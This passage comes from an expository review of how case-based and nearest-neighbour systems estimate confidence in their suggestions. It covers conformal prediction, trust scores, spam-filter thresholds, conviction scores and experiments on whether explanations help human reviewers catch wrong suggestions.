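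The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the query comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. At a 15% error level, the system drops the right action only if its score is among the three highest, which has a probability of at most 3/20. The share of sets that contain the right action, called the coverage, is therefore at least 85%.

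The argument works for any score, even a random number, but a poor score produces sets with too many actions to be useful to the reviewer. As in Cover and Hart's theorem, the "right" action means only the one that people would have recorded.

*Reliable region predictions for automated valuation models* applies conformal prediction with nearest neighbours to property prices, so the prediction set is a price range. In the simplest version, the score is the size of the error. With 19 calibration errors and a 10% error level, the system takes the 18th smallest error, say 30,000 dollars, and turns an estimate of 400,000 into a range from 370,000 to 430,000. A cautious lender could then use the lower end.

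### What the guarantee leaves out

The 85% applies to the sets, not to action A. Suppose that out of 100 queries, 40 get a set with all three actions and 60 get a set with one. If 15 sets leave out the right action, all 15 must be among the 60, because a set with all three actions always includes the right one. A car that acted by itself whenever the set had one action would be wrong in 15 of those 60 cases, or a quarter of the times it acted.

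The coverage is also an average over all kinds of query. Suppose 90% of patients have a common illness and their sets include the right treatment 90% of the time, while the sets for everyone else include it only 40% of the time. The overall coverage is then 85%, and a doctor treating a patient with a rarer illness can't tell from that figure that coverage for such patients is only 40%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 19 calibration cases and an error level of 15%, the coverage a hospital gets varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

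The guarantee depends on the cases and the query being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new drug, a recalibrated sensor or a different mix of patients breaks this condition, but the system will still display the same error level. Selection also breaks it. If only the difficult queries reach a reviewer, coverage among them may be far below the average for all queries.

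The distance ratio also shares a weakness with Dasarathy's measure, because a query far from every stored case can still get a set containing only A.

A designer can make the coverage guarantee hold within each group of queries, such as those from one hospital ward, by calibrating each group separately. This requires more data. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so each ward needs at least 19 cases before the system can exclude anything at a 5% error level, and 40 wards need at least 760.

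Calibrating each action separately can matter even more. If a car needs to brake in 1% of situations, a system that never includes braking can still have 99% coverage. If braking were calibrated separately, the system would have to include it in the guaranteed share of situations that require it.

Grouping cases cannot give a guarantee for one exact query unless the designer makes further assumptions. If no two patients have identical records, the case base contains no information about how often each treatment is right for exactly this patient. Only the set of all treatments is then guaranteed to include the right one. Giving more weight to calibration cases near the query makes the coverage more relevant to the patient, but it relies on fewer cases and on the assumption that errors are similar for nearby patients.

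### Credible case-based inference

Hüllermeier, in *Credible Case-Based Inference Using Similarity Profiles*, derives a guarantee from the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. The system first measures how well that assumption holds in its own case base. It sorts all pairs of cases into bands by how similar their problems are, then builds a similarity profile by recording the least similar pair of solutions in each band.

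Suppose the action is a dose. In pairs of past patients with a similarity above 0.8, the doses never differed by more than 10 mg, and in pairs with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, they never differed by more than 25 mg. A new patient has a similarity of 0.9 to a past patient who took 50 mg, so her dose should be between 40 and 60 mg. She also has a similarity of 0.7 to one who took 80 mg, so it should be between 55 and 105 mg. Only doses from 55 to 60 mg satisfy both limits. If the second past patient had taken 90 mg, no dose would satisfy both, and the reviewer would know that the profile had failed for this query.

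With m bands and n stored cases, the probability that the set misses the right solution is at most

2m/(1 + n)

The bound again follows from symmetry. One pair of cases determines the limit in each band, so at most 2m cases determine the whole profile. A new case can break a limit only if it would become one of those 2m cases. If all n + 1 cases come independently from the same source, each is equally likely to be the newest, which gives the formula. With five bands and 199 cases, the bound is 5%. Hüllermeier points out a similarity to the "strangeness" scores in confidence machines, an early form of conformal prediction.

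The actual error rate can be much lower than the bound. In an artificial example with five bands and 25 cases, the formula guarantees that the set will contain the right value at least 62% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the set contained it almost 90% of the time.

But the sets can be very wide because the profile depends on the worst pair in each band. One patient with a mistyped dose can loosen the limits for everybody, so Hüllermeier also tried leaving out the most extreme pairs. The table shows the results for the fuel economy of 392 cars, with ten bands and each car predicted from the others.

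| Pairs left out of each band | Ranges that contained the true value | Average width, as a share of all values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 64% |
| Most extreme 2% | 83.2% | 38% |
| Most extreme 4% | 70.2% | 29% |

A range that covers 64% of the possible values nearly always contains the true value but is of little use. The method did far better on 209 computer processors, where the strict version's ranges contained the true value 98% of the time and covered only 7% of the possible values. The guarantee holds for any similarity measure, but a bad one makes the ranges wider.

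Another version gives every stored case its own profile, so one odd patient affects only the limits that come from her own record. This usually narrows the ranges but weakens the guarantee. With 100 stored cases and five bands, the system would need 9,999 problems before the bound fell to 5%.

The approach suits doses and prices better than actions such as turning left or right. Two turns are either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity, so one pair of nearly identical situations with different turns removes the limit for its band. In the nine-case example, where A, B and C all occur at about the same distance, the set would probably contain all three.

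### When further information can't change the suggestion

In all the methods so far, the system has the whole query before it makes a suggestion. *Explanation in Recommender Systems* (McSherry, 2005) describes a system that asks for the features one at a time. Its method, incremental nearest neighbour, stops asking once no further answer could change the recommendation.

The system recommends the most similar case. Each feature has a weight w, and a case earns up to w points for matching the customer's wish. A rival gains most on the leading case if the customer asks for exactly what the rival offers. The rival then earns w points, while the leader earns w × s, where s is the similarity of the two cases on that feature. The most a rival can gain is therefore w(1 − s), and the system can eliminate it if

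rival's points + sum of w(1 − s) over the remaining features < leader's points

This saves the system from trying every possible combination of answers. The proof requires the distance on each feature to obey the triangle inequality. Howso's surprisal formula for numerical features violates it, so a system using that formula couldn't rely on this rule.

McSherry demonstrates the method with a collection of over 1,000 holidays. A customer asks for a walking holiday in August, which leaves 972 rivals to the leading case. She chooses the Alps, and 82 remain. Her preferred price of 500 reduces them to ten. Once she says four people are travelling, the system recommends a holiday priced at 529. It tells her that the holiday differs from her wishes only in price and is the best case whatever transport, duration or accommodation she prefers.

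Those three features have weights of 1, 4 and 2. A rival five points behind might still catch up if it differed from the leader in all of them. If it had the same duration as the leader, it could gain at most three points and could not catch up.

On the holiday data, the method needed 25% fewer questions on average than a full query, and on a collection of personal computers it needed 35% fewer. Unlike a vote share or a p-value, the explanation also shows a reviewer which missing facts she can ignore.

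The certainty is only about what the system will recommend. McSherry accepts that the customer may not want the most similar case, and the customer may also change an earlier answer. A doctor might learn that a patient's missing scan can't change the system's suggested treatment. She then has no reason to order the scan for the system, but it might still show her that the treatment is wrong.

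## Tests on data: do these measures predict wrong suggestions?

A measure such as the distance to the nearest contrary case helps a reviewer only if wrong suggestions tend to get worse scores than right ones. Researchers can test this by holding back past cases, as GE did to fit its certainty scores, and marking the system's suggestions for them as right or wrong. They then sort the suggestions by the measure and check whether errors are more common among those with the worst scores.

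Suppose ten held-out suggestions have the following scores.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

A reviewer with time to check only the three lowest scores would find two of the three errors. To sum up the whole ranking, researchers often pair each right suggestion with each wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher score. Here that happens in 16 of 21 pairs, or 76%. This share is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or ROC-AUC in some papers. It is 1 if every error scores below every right suggestion, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

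### Ranking and calibration

The scores in the table average 0.725, and seven of the ten suggestions are right, so the average score is close to the actual success rate. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.76, but the average score would then be about 7% for suggestions that are right 70% of the time. Conversely, the perfectly calibrated system that attaches "80%" to every suggestion has an AUROC of only 0.5.

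*Confidence in classification*, by Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues, measures agreement between many versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which differ in the number of neighbours and the influence of each vote. The paper calls a classification "sure" if more than 99% of the versions agree on it. On the Pima data, a standard set of diabetes records, 93% of the test cases were sure, and a fifth of those were wrong. About 60% of the few unsure cases were wrong. Agreement between the versions therefore helped to locate errors, but it overstated the chance of being right, since 20% of the sure cases were wrong rather than the 1% that "99%" might suggest.

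A designer can often repair poor calibration by fitting a curve to past results. But a curve that always rises leaves the order of the suggestions unchanged, so it can't repair a poor ranking. Krzanowski and colleagues describe a classifier that is consistently right when its score is around 0.6 but occasionally wrong when it is around 0.8. A reviewer who checked only answers scoring below 0.7 would check the reliable ones and miss the errors.

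### A spam filter

Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2005), in *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter*, tested several measures on their working filter, ECUE. ECUE marks an email as spam only if all the nearest stored emails are spam, so the vote share is 100% for everything in the spam folder and can't help a user find legitimate emails put there by mistake. The researchers wanted to know how much of the folder the user could safely ignore.

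Their five measures all use distances or similarities between emails. One is how far down the list of similar emails the first legitimate ones appear. Another divides the similarity to the nearest spam by the similarity to the nearest legitimate emails, much as Dasarathy's measure compares two distances. The other three use only the k nearest emails.

The researchers used five collections of email from two people. After editing, the collections averaged about 700 emails each. ECUE classified each email using the other emails in its collection. For each measure, the researchers set the threshold just high enough to exclude every legitimate email that ECUE had marked as spam. The table shows how much of the email marked as spam was still above the threshold.

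| Measure | Worst collection | Best collection |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the nearest legitimate emails | 23% | 76% |
| Similarity ratio | 16% | 84% |
| Similarity ratio within the k nearest | 21% | 91% |
| Total similarity of the spam among the k nearest | 21% | 91% |
| Average similarity of that spam | 20% | 91% |
| Any of the five above its own threshold | 55% | 94% |

Each single measure averaged between 49% and 55% over the five collections, while the combined rule in the last row averaged 79%. The thresholds also varied widely between collections. For the similarity ratio within the k nearest, they ranged from 58 to 991, partly because the best k differed. A threshold that suits one mailbox may therefore be useless for another.

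This criterion is much stricter than the AUROC, because a single legitimate email with a very high score sets the threshold for the whole folder. Naive Bayes, a common statistical method for filtering spam, got 0% on two of the collections because some legitimate emails had the highest possible score.

Delany and colleagues point out that the figures in the table are optimistic, because they set the thresholds on the same emails they used for the test. They then ran a fairer test with two further collections. They built each case base from the first 1,000 emails and had ECUE classify the later ones, more than 10,000 in all, in order of date. Again, about 85% of the emails ECUE marked as spam were above a threshold. ECUE wrongly marked 34 legitimate emails as spam, and ten of these were above a threshold.

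A user who checked only the remaining 15% of the folder would have found 24 of the 34 mistakes, whereas checking 15% at random would have found about five. The measures were useful, but not safe enough to let anyone ignore the rest of the folder. Five of the ten missed emails were important, and one was a car hire quotation. The researchers also had to recalculate the thresholds every month and whenever a high-scoring mistake was discovered, which requires somebody to find such mistakes.

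*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) proposes a similar rule for neural networks. The network answers "unknown" if its output is farther from the average correct output than a set limit. A cautious designer can set that limit at the smallest distance among past errors. As the ten missed emails show, such a rule can still miss errors, because a future error can look more certain than any past one.

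### The trust score

The best-known measure of this kind outside case-based reasoning is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced. For each action, the method first discards a chosen fraction of the stored cases, namely those in the sparsest areas, since they may be outliers. The score is then

trust score = distance to the nearest remaining case with a different action ÷ distance to the nearest remaining case with the suggested action

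In the patent's nine-case example, with no cases discarded, the trust score of action A is 1.2/1.1, or 1.09. Without the trust score's filtering step, Dasarathy's confidence equals 1 − 1/(trust score), so the two measures always rank suggestions in the same order and have the same AUROC. The meaningful difference is the filter, which addresses the main weakness of Dasarathy's measure, its sensitivity to a single bad record.

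Jiang and colleagues used stored cases to check suggestions from other kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests. A trust score below 1 means that the nearest case left after filtering has a different action from the one the model suggested. In a system that copies its nearest case, the score can fall below 1 only if the filter has removed the copied case. The score can still show how close the decision was, but it no longer compares two methods.

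The tests of the trust score used three kinds of model and five small data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Half of each data set was used to compute the scores and the other half for testing. The tests counted how many of the lowest-scoring suggestions were wrong and how many of the highest-scoring ones were right, at a range of percentage cutoffs. The trust score consistently did better than the model's own confidence. It also did better than a plain ratio of distances to the two nearest classes, which ignores the model's suggestion. That comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking the suggestion against a second opinion. It doesn't show how well the plain ratio would find a nearest-neighbour system's own errors.

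The trust score's advantage shrank as the researchers trained a neural network to higher accuracy on handwritten digits. On larger image collections, the score brought little or no improvement, and the researchers describe the result on one collection, CIFAR-100, as essentially negative.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that, if there are enough cases and their groups are well enough separated, the model probably agrees with the best possible rule when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. But even the best possible rule makes errors, so, as they note, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the score can predict misclassification.

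*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), by other researchers, uses the score differently, to estimate how far down the model's list of likely answers the true one lies. The aim is to make conformal prediction sets more dependable for difficult queries.

### Recent tests on images

Two studies from late 2026 compare distances with a neural network's own confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top answer.

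Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. It misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The AUROC for finding these errors was 0.923 using the network's confidence and 0.822 using the distance from an image to the average of its suggested class. The distance therefore contained information about errors, but combining it with the confidence and a related measure, entropy, gave an AUROC of 0.881, which is worse than confidence alone. Gogulapati notes that the combined score was fitted to estimate the probability of an error, which is a different goal from ranking.

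The difference also affects how much a reviewer has to check. Entropy is higher the more evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With a threshold on entropy, the system accepted 85% of the images, and 2% of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked the other 15% would find about three quarters of the errors. With the combined score, the reviewer would have to check 19% to find about as many. Gogulapati trained one network once, on one data set, and didn't test it under changed conditions.

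Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, did test changed conditions. They ran five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. Seventy-five sets contained photographs with one of 15 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths. Of the other two, one contained natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and the other contained drawings and other renditions of objects. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the errors of three of the networks.

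| Measure | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Distance to nearby training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Shin and Kim's combined score | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first network, plain distance predicted wrong suggestions no better than chance. It ignores the class the network suggested, so it can show only that an image is unusual. The trust score uses the classes and did far better, but it equalled or beat the network's own confidence in only 17 of the 385 combinations of network and image set. In the worst combination, its AUROC was 0.13 lower than the confidence's.

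The combined score, CANARY, compares an image only with correctly classified training images from the suggested class. It ignores the main directions in which the images vary, because the network's confidence already reflects most of that information. It then combines the resulting distance with the confidence. Shin and Kim report that it equalled or beat the confidence alone in 379 of the 385 combinations, although the gains in the table are small. They were largest where the network's confidence was least reliable. An earlier method, in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), also combines the similarity of neighbouring cases with the model's output.

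CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. The equivalent in a case base is a query whose most similar cases all have the wrong action for it.

These results don't transfer directly to case-based systems. A nearest-neighbour system has no separate network to provide a confidence score, and its closest equivalent is the vote share. The image studies also measured distance with hundreds of features, which can make distances hard to tell apart. The trust score did best on small tables of data that look more like an ordinary case base. A designer would need to test whether distance adds anything to the vote share. The spam filter results suggest that it can, since the measures found most of the mistakes among emails with unanimous votes.

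### Using past cases to judge a neural network

Gates and colleagues also used a case-based system for a second opinion, but on numerical predictions. They gave a neural network and a simple nearest-case system the same training data and compared three ways of estimating confidence in the network's answer:

- The "naïve" method takes the case-based system's confidence in its own answer, subtracts the distance between the two answers, and ignores the sign.
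- The second method applies Cheetham's curve fitting to the same two quantities.
- The third takes a weighted average of four quantities: the closeness of the two answers, the case-based system's confidence, the share of problems that system can solve, and the network's overall accuracy.

The first method is flawed because it can produce a high score when neither system gives a reason for confidence. If the case-based confidence is 0.1 and the distance between the answers is 0.9, the result is 0.8, even though the two systems disagree.

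Gates and colleagues used four UCI data sets with between 209 and 4,137 cases. They ranked the network's answers by confidence and by actual error, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for no relation. They chose this measure because they consider putting the answers in the right order more important than giving each one the right score.

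The weighted average did best overall. Its correlation was very strong on two data sets, including one where the network was within the accepted error only 9% of the time, and weak to moderate on the other two. The case-based system's confidence alone had almost no relation to the network's errors, except on one data set.

The weights help to explain this. They were 3 for the closeness of the answers, 0.25 for case-based confidence, 1.5 for the share of solvable problems and 3 for the network's accuracy. The last two describe whole systems, so they are the same for every query and can't affect the ranking. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on how close the two systems' answers were, which had 12 times the weight of case-based confidence.

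This is evidence that disagreement between two different methods is a useful warning for a reviewer. It is weaker evidence against the case-based confidence score, because Cheetham designed that score to predict the case-based system's own errors, and this test compared it with a neural network's errors.

### Looking for weak areas in advance

All these tests use queries with known answers. Mülâyim and Arcos (2010), in *Predicting Dubiosity in CBR Systems*, instead invent queries to find areas of a case base where the system would have low confidence. Maintainers could then collect more cases in those areas before real queries arrive.

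They use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random queries and repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising ones. A query is promising if the system has low confidence in its answer and the query is fairly close to a stored case, so that the search avoids impossible situations. A second search then looks for more low-confidence queries near those already found.

Mülâyim and Arcos tried this on 100 animals in seven classes, each described by 16 features, including hair, fins and number of legs. They added rules to exclude impossible animals, such as those with both hair and feathers. Depending on the settings, the first search found between 6 and 29 doubtful animals on average, and the second brought the total to between 108 and 243. These totals rose when the search ran for longer or started with more queries, so they don't measure how weak the case base is.

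The experiment also can't show whether the system's answers were wrong, because nobody knows the true class of an invented animal. It relies on the confidence measure to pick out areas where errors are likely. That measure was the similarity ratio within the k nearest cases, which also cleared 91% of the supposed spam in one mailbox and 21% in another.

### Conviction and unusual records

The most detailed published test of conviction scores comes from Howso itself and is about unusual records. In their 2025 paper, Hazard and colleagues replaced the known anomalies in 41 data sets with the same number of artificial ones, split equally among four types: local, global, dependency and cluster. Dependency anomalies break the usual relations between features. The researchers ran each method five times on each data set.

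| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity conviction alone | 0.7715 | 0.2520 |
| Surprisal contribution conviction alone | 0.8755 | 0.2906 |
| Plain nearest-neighbour distance | 0.8799 | 0.3029 |
| Full Howso method | 0.8955 | 0.3126 |

ROC-AUC is calculated as before, but each pair is now an anomaly and a normal record. A value of 0.7715 means the anomaly looks more suspicious in about 77% of pairs. PR-AUC is roughly the share of flagged records that are real anomalies, averaged as the threshold becomes looser. Even the best method reaches only 0.31, so on average most of its alarms are false.

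Similarity conviction alone did worse than 12 of the 16 methods from other researchers, although the paper favours it as a measure for single cases. Surprisal contribution conviction did about as well as plain distance, a measure Hazard and colleagues describe as conceptually similar. The full method, which does more than compute a single conviction score, came first, 0.016 ahead of plain distance.

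A perfect result on this benchmark wouldn't mean that a method can find wrong suggestions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are unusual, and the system gets 20 of them wrong, along with 90 of the 900 ordinary ones. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unusual queries has a ROC-AUC of 1 for anomalies, but a reviewer who checks only those queries will find 20 of the 110 errors. The same flag has a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 for telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

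Real results show a similar gap. Plain distance came second in Howso's benchmark for finding unusual records, but Shin and Kim found that it was at or near chance for spotting the errors of two of the three networks in the table above. The data were very different, as Howso used tables of records and Shin and Kim used images. Still, a measure that scores well at finding unusual records needs a separate test on errors.

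There appears to be no independent test of whether conviction predicts wrong suggestions. In 2019 Hazard and colleagues wrote that conviction can sometimes act as a proxy for confidence in the data, and the patent describes it as a proxy for accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Howso, tested the company's methods on classification, regression and anomaly detection. The 2025 paper adds tests of causal discovery, synthetic data and other tasks. None of the tests it reports ranks suggestions by conviction and counts the errors at each level.

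Such a test would not need new data. According to the 2025 paper, the software was right about 83% of the time on average across 145 classification data sets, so there should be plenty of errors to study. Someone would need to calculate the AUROC for each version of conviction and compare it with that of the vote share, which the system already provides. For prediction conviction, the AUROC could even be below 0.5, meaning that wrong suggestions tend to have higher conviction than right ones, because large typical errors in a neighbourhood raise the score.

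## Experiments with human reviewers

Conviction or some other score could rank wrong suggestions below right ones and still be useless, because the people reading it might accept the same suggestions as before. Only experiments with people can show whether explanation data improves their decisions.

Some researchers ask people how good, convincing or trustworthy they find an explanation. Others record what people decide and count the wrong suggestions they accept. An explanation can get high ratings and still lead people to accept more wrong suggestions, because a well-matched past case may make a wrong suggestion more convincing too.

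Accepted mistakes can't be the only measure, since a reviewer could avoid them all by rejecting every suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses two measures for occasions when a person initially disagrees with the system. Over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions the person switches to, and under-reliance is the share of right suggestions the person doesn't switch to. If an explanation just makes people more likely to accept suggestions, whether or not they are right, under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises.

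### Accuracy, confidence and trust in one experiment

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured opinions and decisions in the same people. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation was a set of parts of past images that the model had matched with the current one. The clinicians judged 65 images at each stage.

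| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

In this experiment, appropriate reliance means relying on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician and not when it was less accurate. The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their answers but did not clearly improve the answers. The rise in confidence was the only statistically significant change between the last two columns.

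Clinicians' results varied widely around the averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with the explanations than without them. The clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, but they gave those opinions at the end. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

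The model's average error was 9.4 days, so a clinician who always copied its predictions would have had a smaller error than the group did at any stage. An explanation could therefore reduce the error just by persuading people to copy the model. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging models that explain their predictions with typical examples, lists only two studies that tested the explanations on people. Only one of them, the ultrasound experiment, involved clinicians. The survey recommends testing whether clinicians decide better with an explanation than with the prediction alone, which is a stricter test than a comparison with unaided clinicians.

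Another recent experiment had a similar result on that test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The system was right about 76% of the time, as the researchers had told them, so most would probably have scored higher if they had accepted its answers more often.

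### Ratings of similar and contrary cases

The most direct evidence on contrary cases comes from a 2023 experiment at Indiana University. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson used a system that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, based on 85 cases of people leaving a pub. They recruited 110 people and analysed the results of the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. Most participants were young and well educated, and 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

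In each trial, the participant entered a drinker's details and received a prediction with one of four explanations:

- the most similar case alone;
- the most similar case with a table of similarities and differences;
- the most similar case with the same comparison in sentences;
- the most similar case together with the nearest contrary case.

Everyone saw each form three times. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision ("goodness"), whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

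The form of explanation with the contrary case received the lowest ratings, although the researchers had expected the contrary case to help people see how far the most similar case applied. The table shows how much higher the other forms scored, after adjustment for the similarity of the case and for wrong predictions. Each figure is the midpoint of a published interval.

| Form of explanation | Goodness | Convincingness | Trust |
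|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar case alone | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| With a comparison table | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| With a comparison in sentences | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.26 |

All nine differences are statistically significant with the adjustment, but two are not without it, including the difference in goodness between the most similar case alone and the form with the contrary case. The differences are modest, and the form with the contrary case averaged above the neutral score of 3.

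Individual preferences also varied. In one of the three groups, 26 participants filled in all the details at once. Of these, 46% gave higher trust ratings to the most similar case alone, 31% gave higher ratings to the version with the contrary case, and the rest rated the two equally. The other 63 participants answered the system's questions one at a time, in one of two orders. This made no significant difference to the ratings, and neither did repeated exposure to the same form.

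### Is lower trust a fault?

These results give designers who want people to like the system a reason to hide the contrary case, but they may also be a reason to show it to reviewers. Gates and colleagues deliberately chose the 12 drinkers so that about half the predictions were wrong, without telling participants which ones. A system that is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so participants should not have trusted its future decisions, and the contrary case moved their ratings in the right direction. A contrary case also naturally makes an explanation less convincing, because it is evidence against the suggestion.

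Lower trust is useful only if people lose more trust in wrong predictions than in right ones. Suppose people give both right and wrong predictions an average rating of 3.9 when they see only the most similar case. If the contrary case lowers both ratings to 3.6, people have become more sceptical but no better at finding mistakes. If it lowers only the rating for wrong predictions, to 3.3, the overall average is again 3.6, but people have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

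The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities. Whether a prediction was wrong affected all three ratings, and Gates and colleagues suspect, but don't claim, that wrong predictions scored lower. They don't report separate ratings for right and wrong predictions under each form of explanation. The participants also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the number of wrong predictions they would have caught is unknown.

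A 2006 study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh gives some support to the view that contrary cases correct people's trust. One of its subjects was whether to admit children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital or discharge them. According to Gates and colleagues, contrary cases had little effect overall in that study but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. This is when reviewers need them most, although a recommendation that somebody thinks is wrong may still be right.

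### Earlier ratings

The first experiment on past cases as explanations, by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey in 2003, also used predictions about drinkers. According to Gates and Leake, 37 people judged how convincing a prediction was when it came with no explanation, with the past case it was based on, or with a rule. They found the cases clearly more convincing than the rules. This result encouraged researchers who believed that people find past examples natural, but a convincing explanation is a drawback when the prediction is wrong.

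The bronchiolitis study had more expert participants. In one part, 106 specialists judged their confidence in the system and whether it had chosen an appropriate case. In another, 14 specialists said whether the nearest case or a more marginal one better explained the decision. They preferred the marginal cases for bronchiolitis, but people did not prefer them in two other domains, including blood alcohol. The advantage of these a fortiori cases therefore seems to depend on the domain, even though the argument for them is the same in every domain.

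Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle tested a compromise with 12 people in 2005. Their system added a contrary case only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With this approach, reviewers don't have to read a counterargument to every routine suggestion, but they also don't see one when the system is wrong with high confidence.

### Whether cases help people catch mistakes

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people in six groups of 48 decided whether to approve loans. One group had no AI system, and another saw the system's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. The other four also saw an explanation, which was the three nearest past applications, three synthetic counterfactuals, the contribution of each feature, or a rule. After eight practice loans with feedback, everyone decided the same eight loans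 without feedback. The system was wrong about three of these eight.

Showing participants the nearest applications did not significantly improve accuracy, possibly because the display gave the system's prediction for each neighbour instead of the actual outcome. Participants could see that the system treated similar applicants alike, but not whether its predictions about them had been right.

The synthetic counterfactuals came closer to a significant overall improvement in accuracy, with a p-value of 0.015 against the researchers' threshold of 0.01. A later, exploratory analysis separated the system's right suggestions from its wrong ones. If wrong suggestions are the baseline in that analysis, the published coefficients mean that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the system was wrong and barely changed them when it was right. Reviewers would want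 this pattern, but it depends on three wrong suggestions and needs to be tested again with many more.

However, the participants found the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the feature contributions. If Cau and Spano had asked only for ratings, they might have rejected the one kind of explanation that showed signs of exposing mistakes.

### When people see how the system did on similar cases

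An earlier experiment gave people more information about the neighbours. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half predicted whether somebody earned more than 50,000 dollars, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Participants judged 16 people without help, then judged the same 16 with an AI system's predictions. For eight of these, they also saw the weight of each feature. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest past cases, each with the system's prediction and the true answer.

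The table adds up the published counts for both tasks.

| Explanation | System's prediction | Correct alone | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Wrong | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |
| Two nearest cases | Wrong | 38 of 78 | 34 of 78 |
| Feature weights | Right | 95 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Two nearest cases | Right | 88 of 130 | 114 of 130 |

When the system was right, people gave the same number of correct answers with either explanation. When it was wrong, those who saw feature weights lost about half the correct answers they had given on their own, while those who saw past cases lost only a few. Overall accuracy was about 71% with past cases and 62.5% with feature weights, which was also the accuracy of the system alone.

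The counts also show that past cases helped most when the system had been wrong about both neighbours. People saw past cases in 78 judgements where the system's present prediction was wrong. In 23 of these, the system had also been wrong about both neighbours, and people gave the correct answer in 20. In the other 55, it had been right about at least one neighbour, and people gave the correct answer in only 14. Whenever the system had been wrong about both neighbours in this experiment, its present prediction was also wrong.

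Participants could not have achieved these results by copying the neighbours' true answers, which would have been right only about 60% of the time. They compared the details and sometimes learned something new. One participant changed a guess from psychologist to teacher after noticing that a similar biography mentioned the same organisation.

A case-based system could give a similar warning by solving each retrieved case from the others and showing the reviewer whether its answer was right. A doctor may find it more useful to read "The system gets both of these patients wrong" than to see a similarity of 0.93.

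The evidence is still thin. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory and urge caution with the p-values. They also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so although the past cases did better than feature weights, they may have done no better than predictions alone.

### Experiments in which examples did worse

Other researchers have found examples less helpful. Chen and colleagues report that Wang and Yin found in 2021 that example-based explanations did less than feature-based ones to improve appropriate reliance. According to Cau and Spano, Wang and Yin compared nearest neighbours, counterfactuals and two kinds of feature explanation in a related 2022 paper, using predictions of whether offenders would reoffend. For people with some knowledge of the subject, feature contributions met more of the researchers' three goals of understanding, awareness of uncertainty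 and well-placed trust.

Examples can also make mistakes look reasonable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people, in which a case-based system supplied similar examples for a neural network's image classifications. People who saw the examples judged the network's mistakes to be more correct. Kenny, Ford and others studied the question again in a 2021 paper. According to Gates and colleagues, that work had 184 participants, and the examples mainly affected how people understood the network's mistakes.

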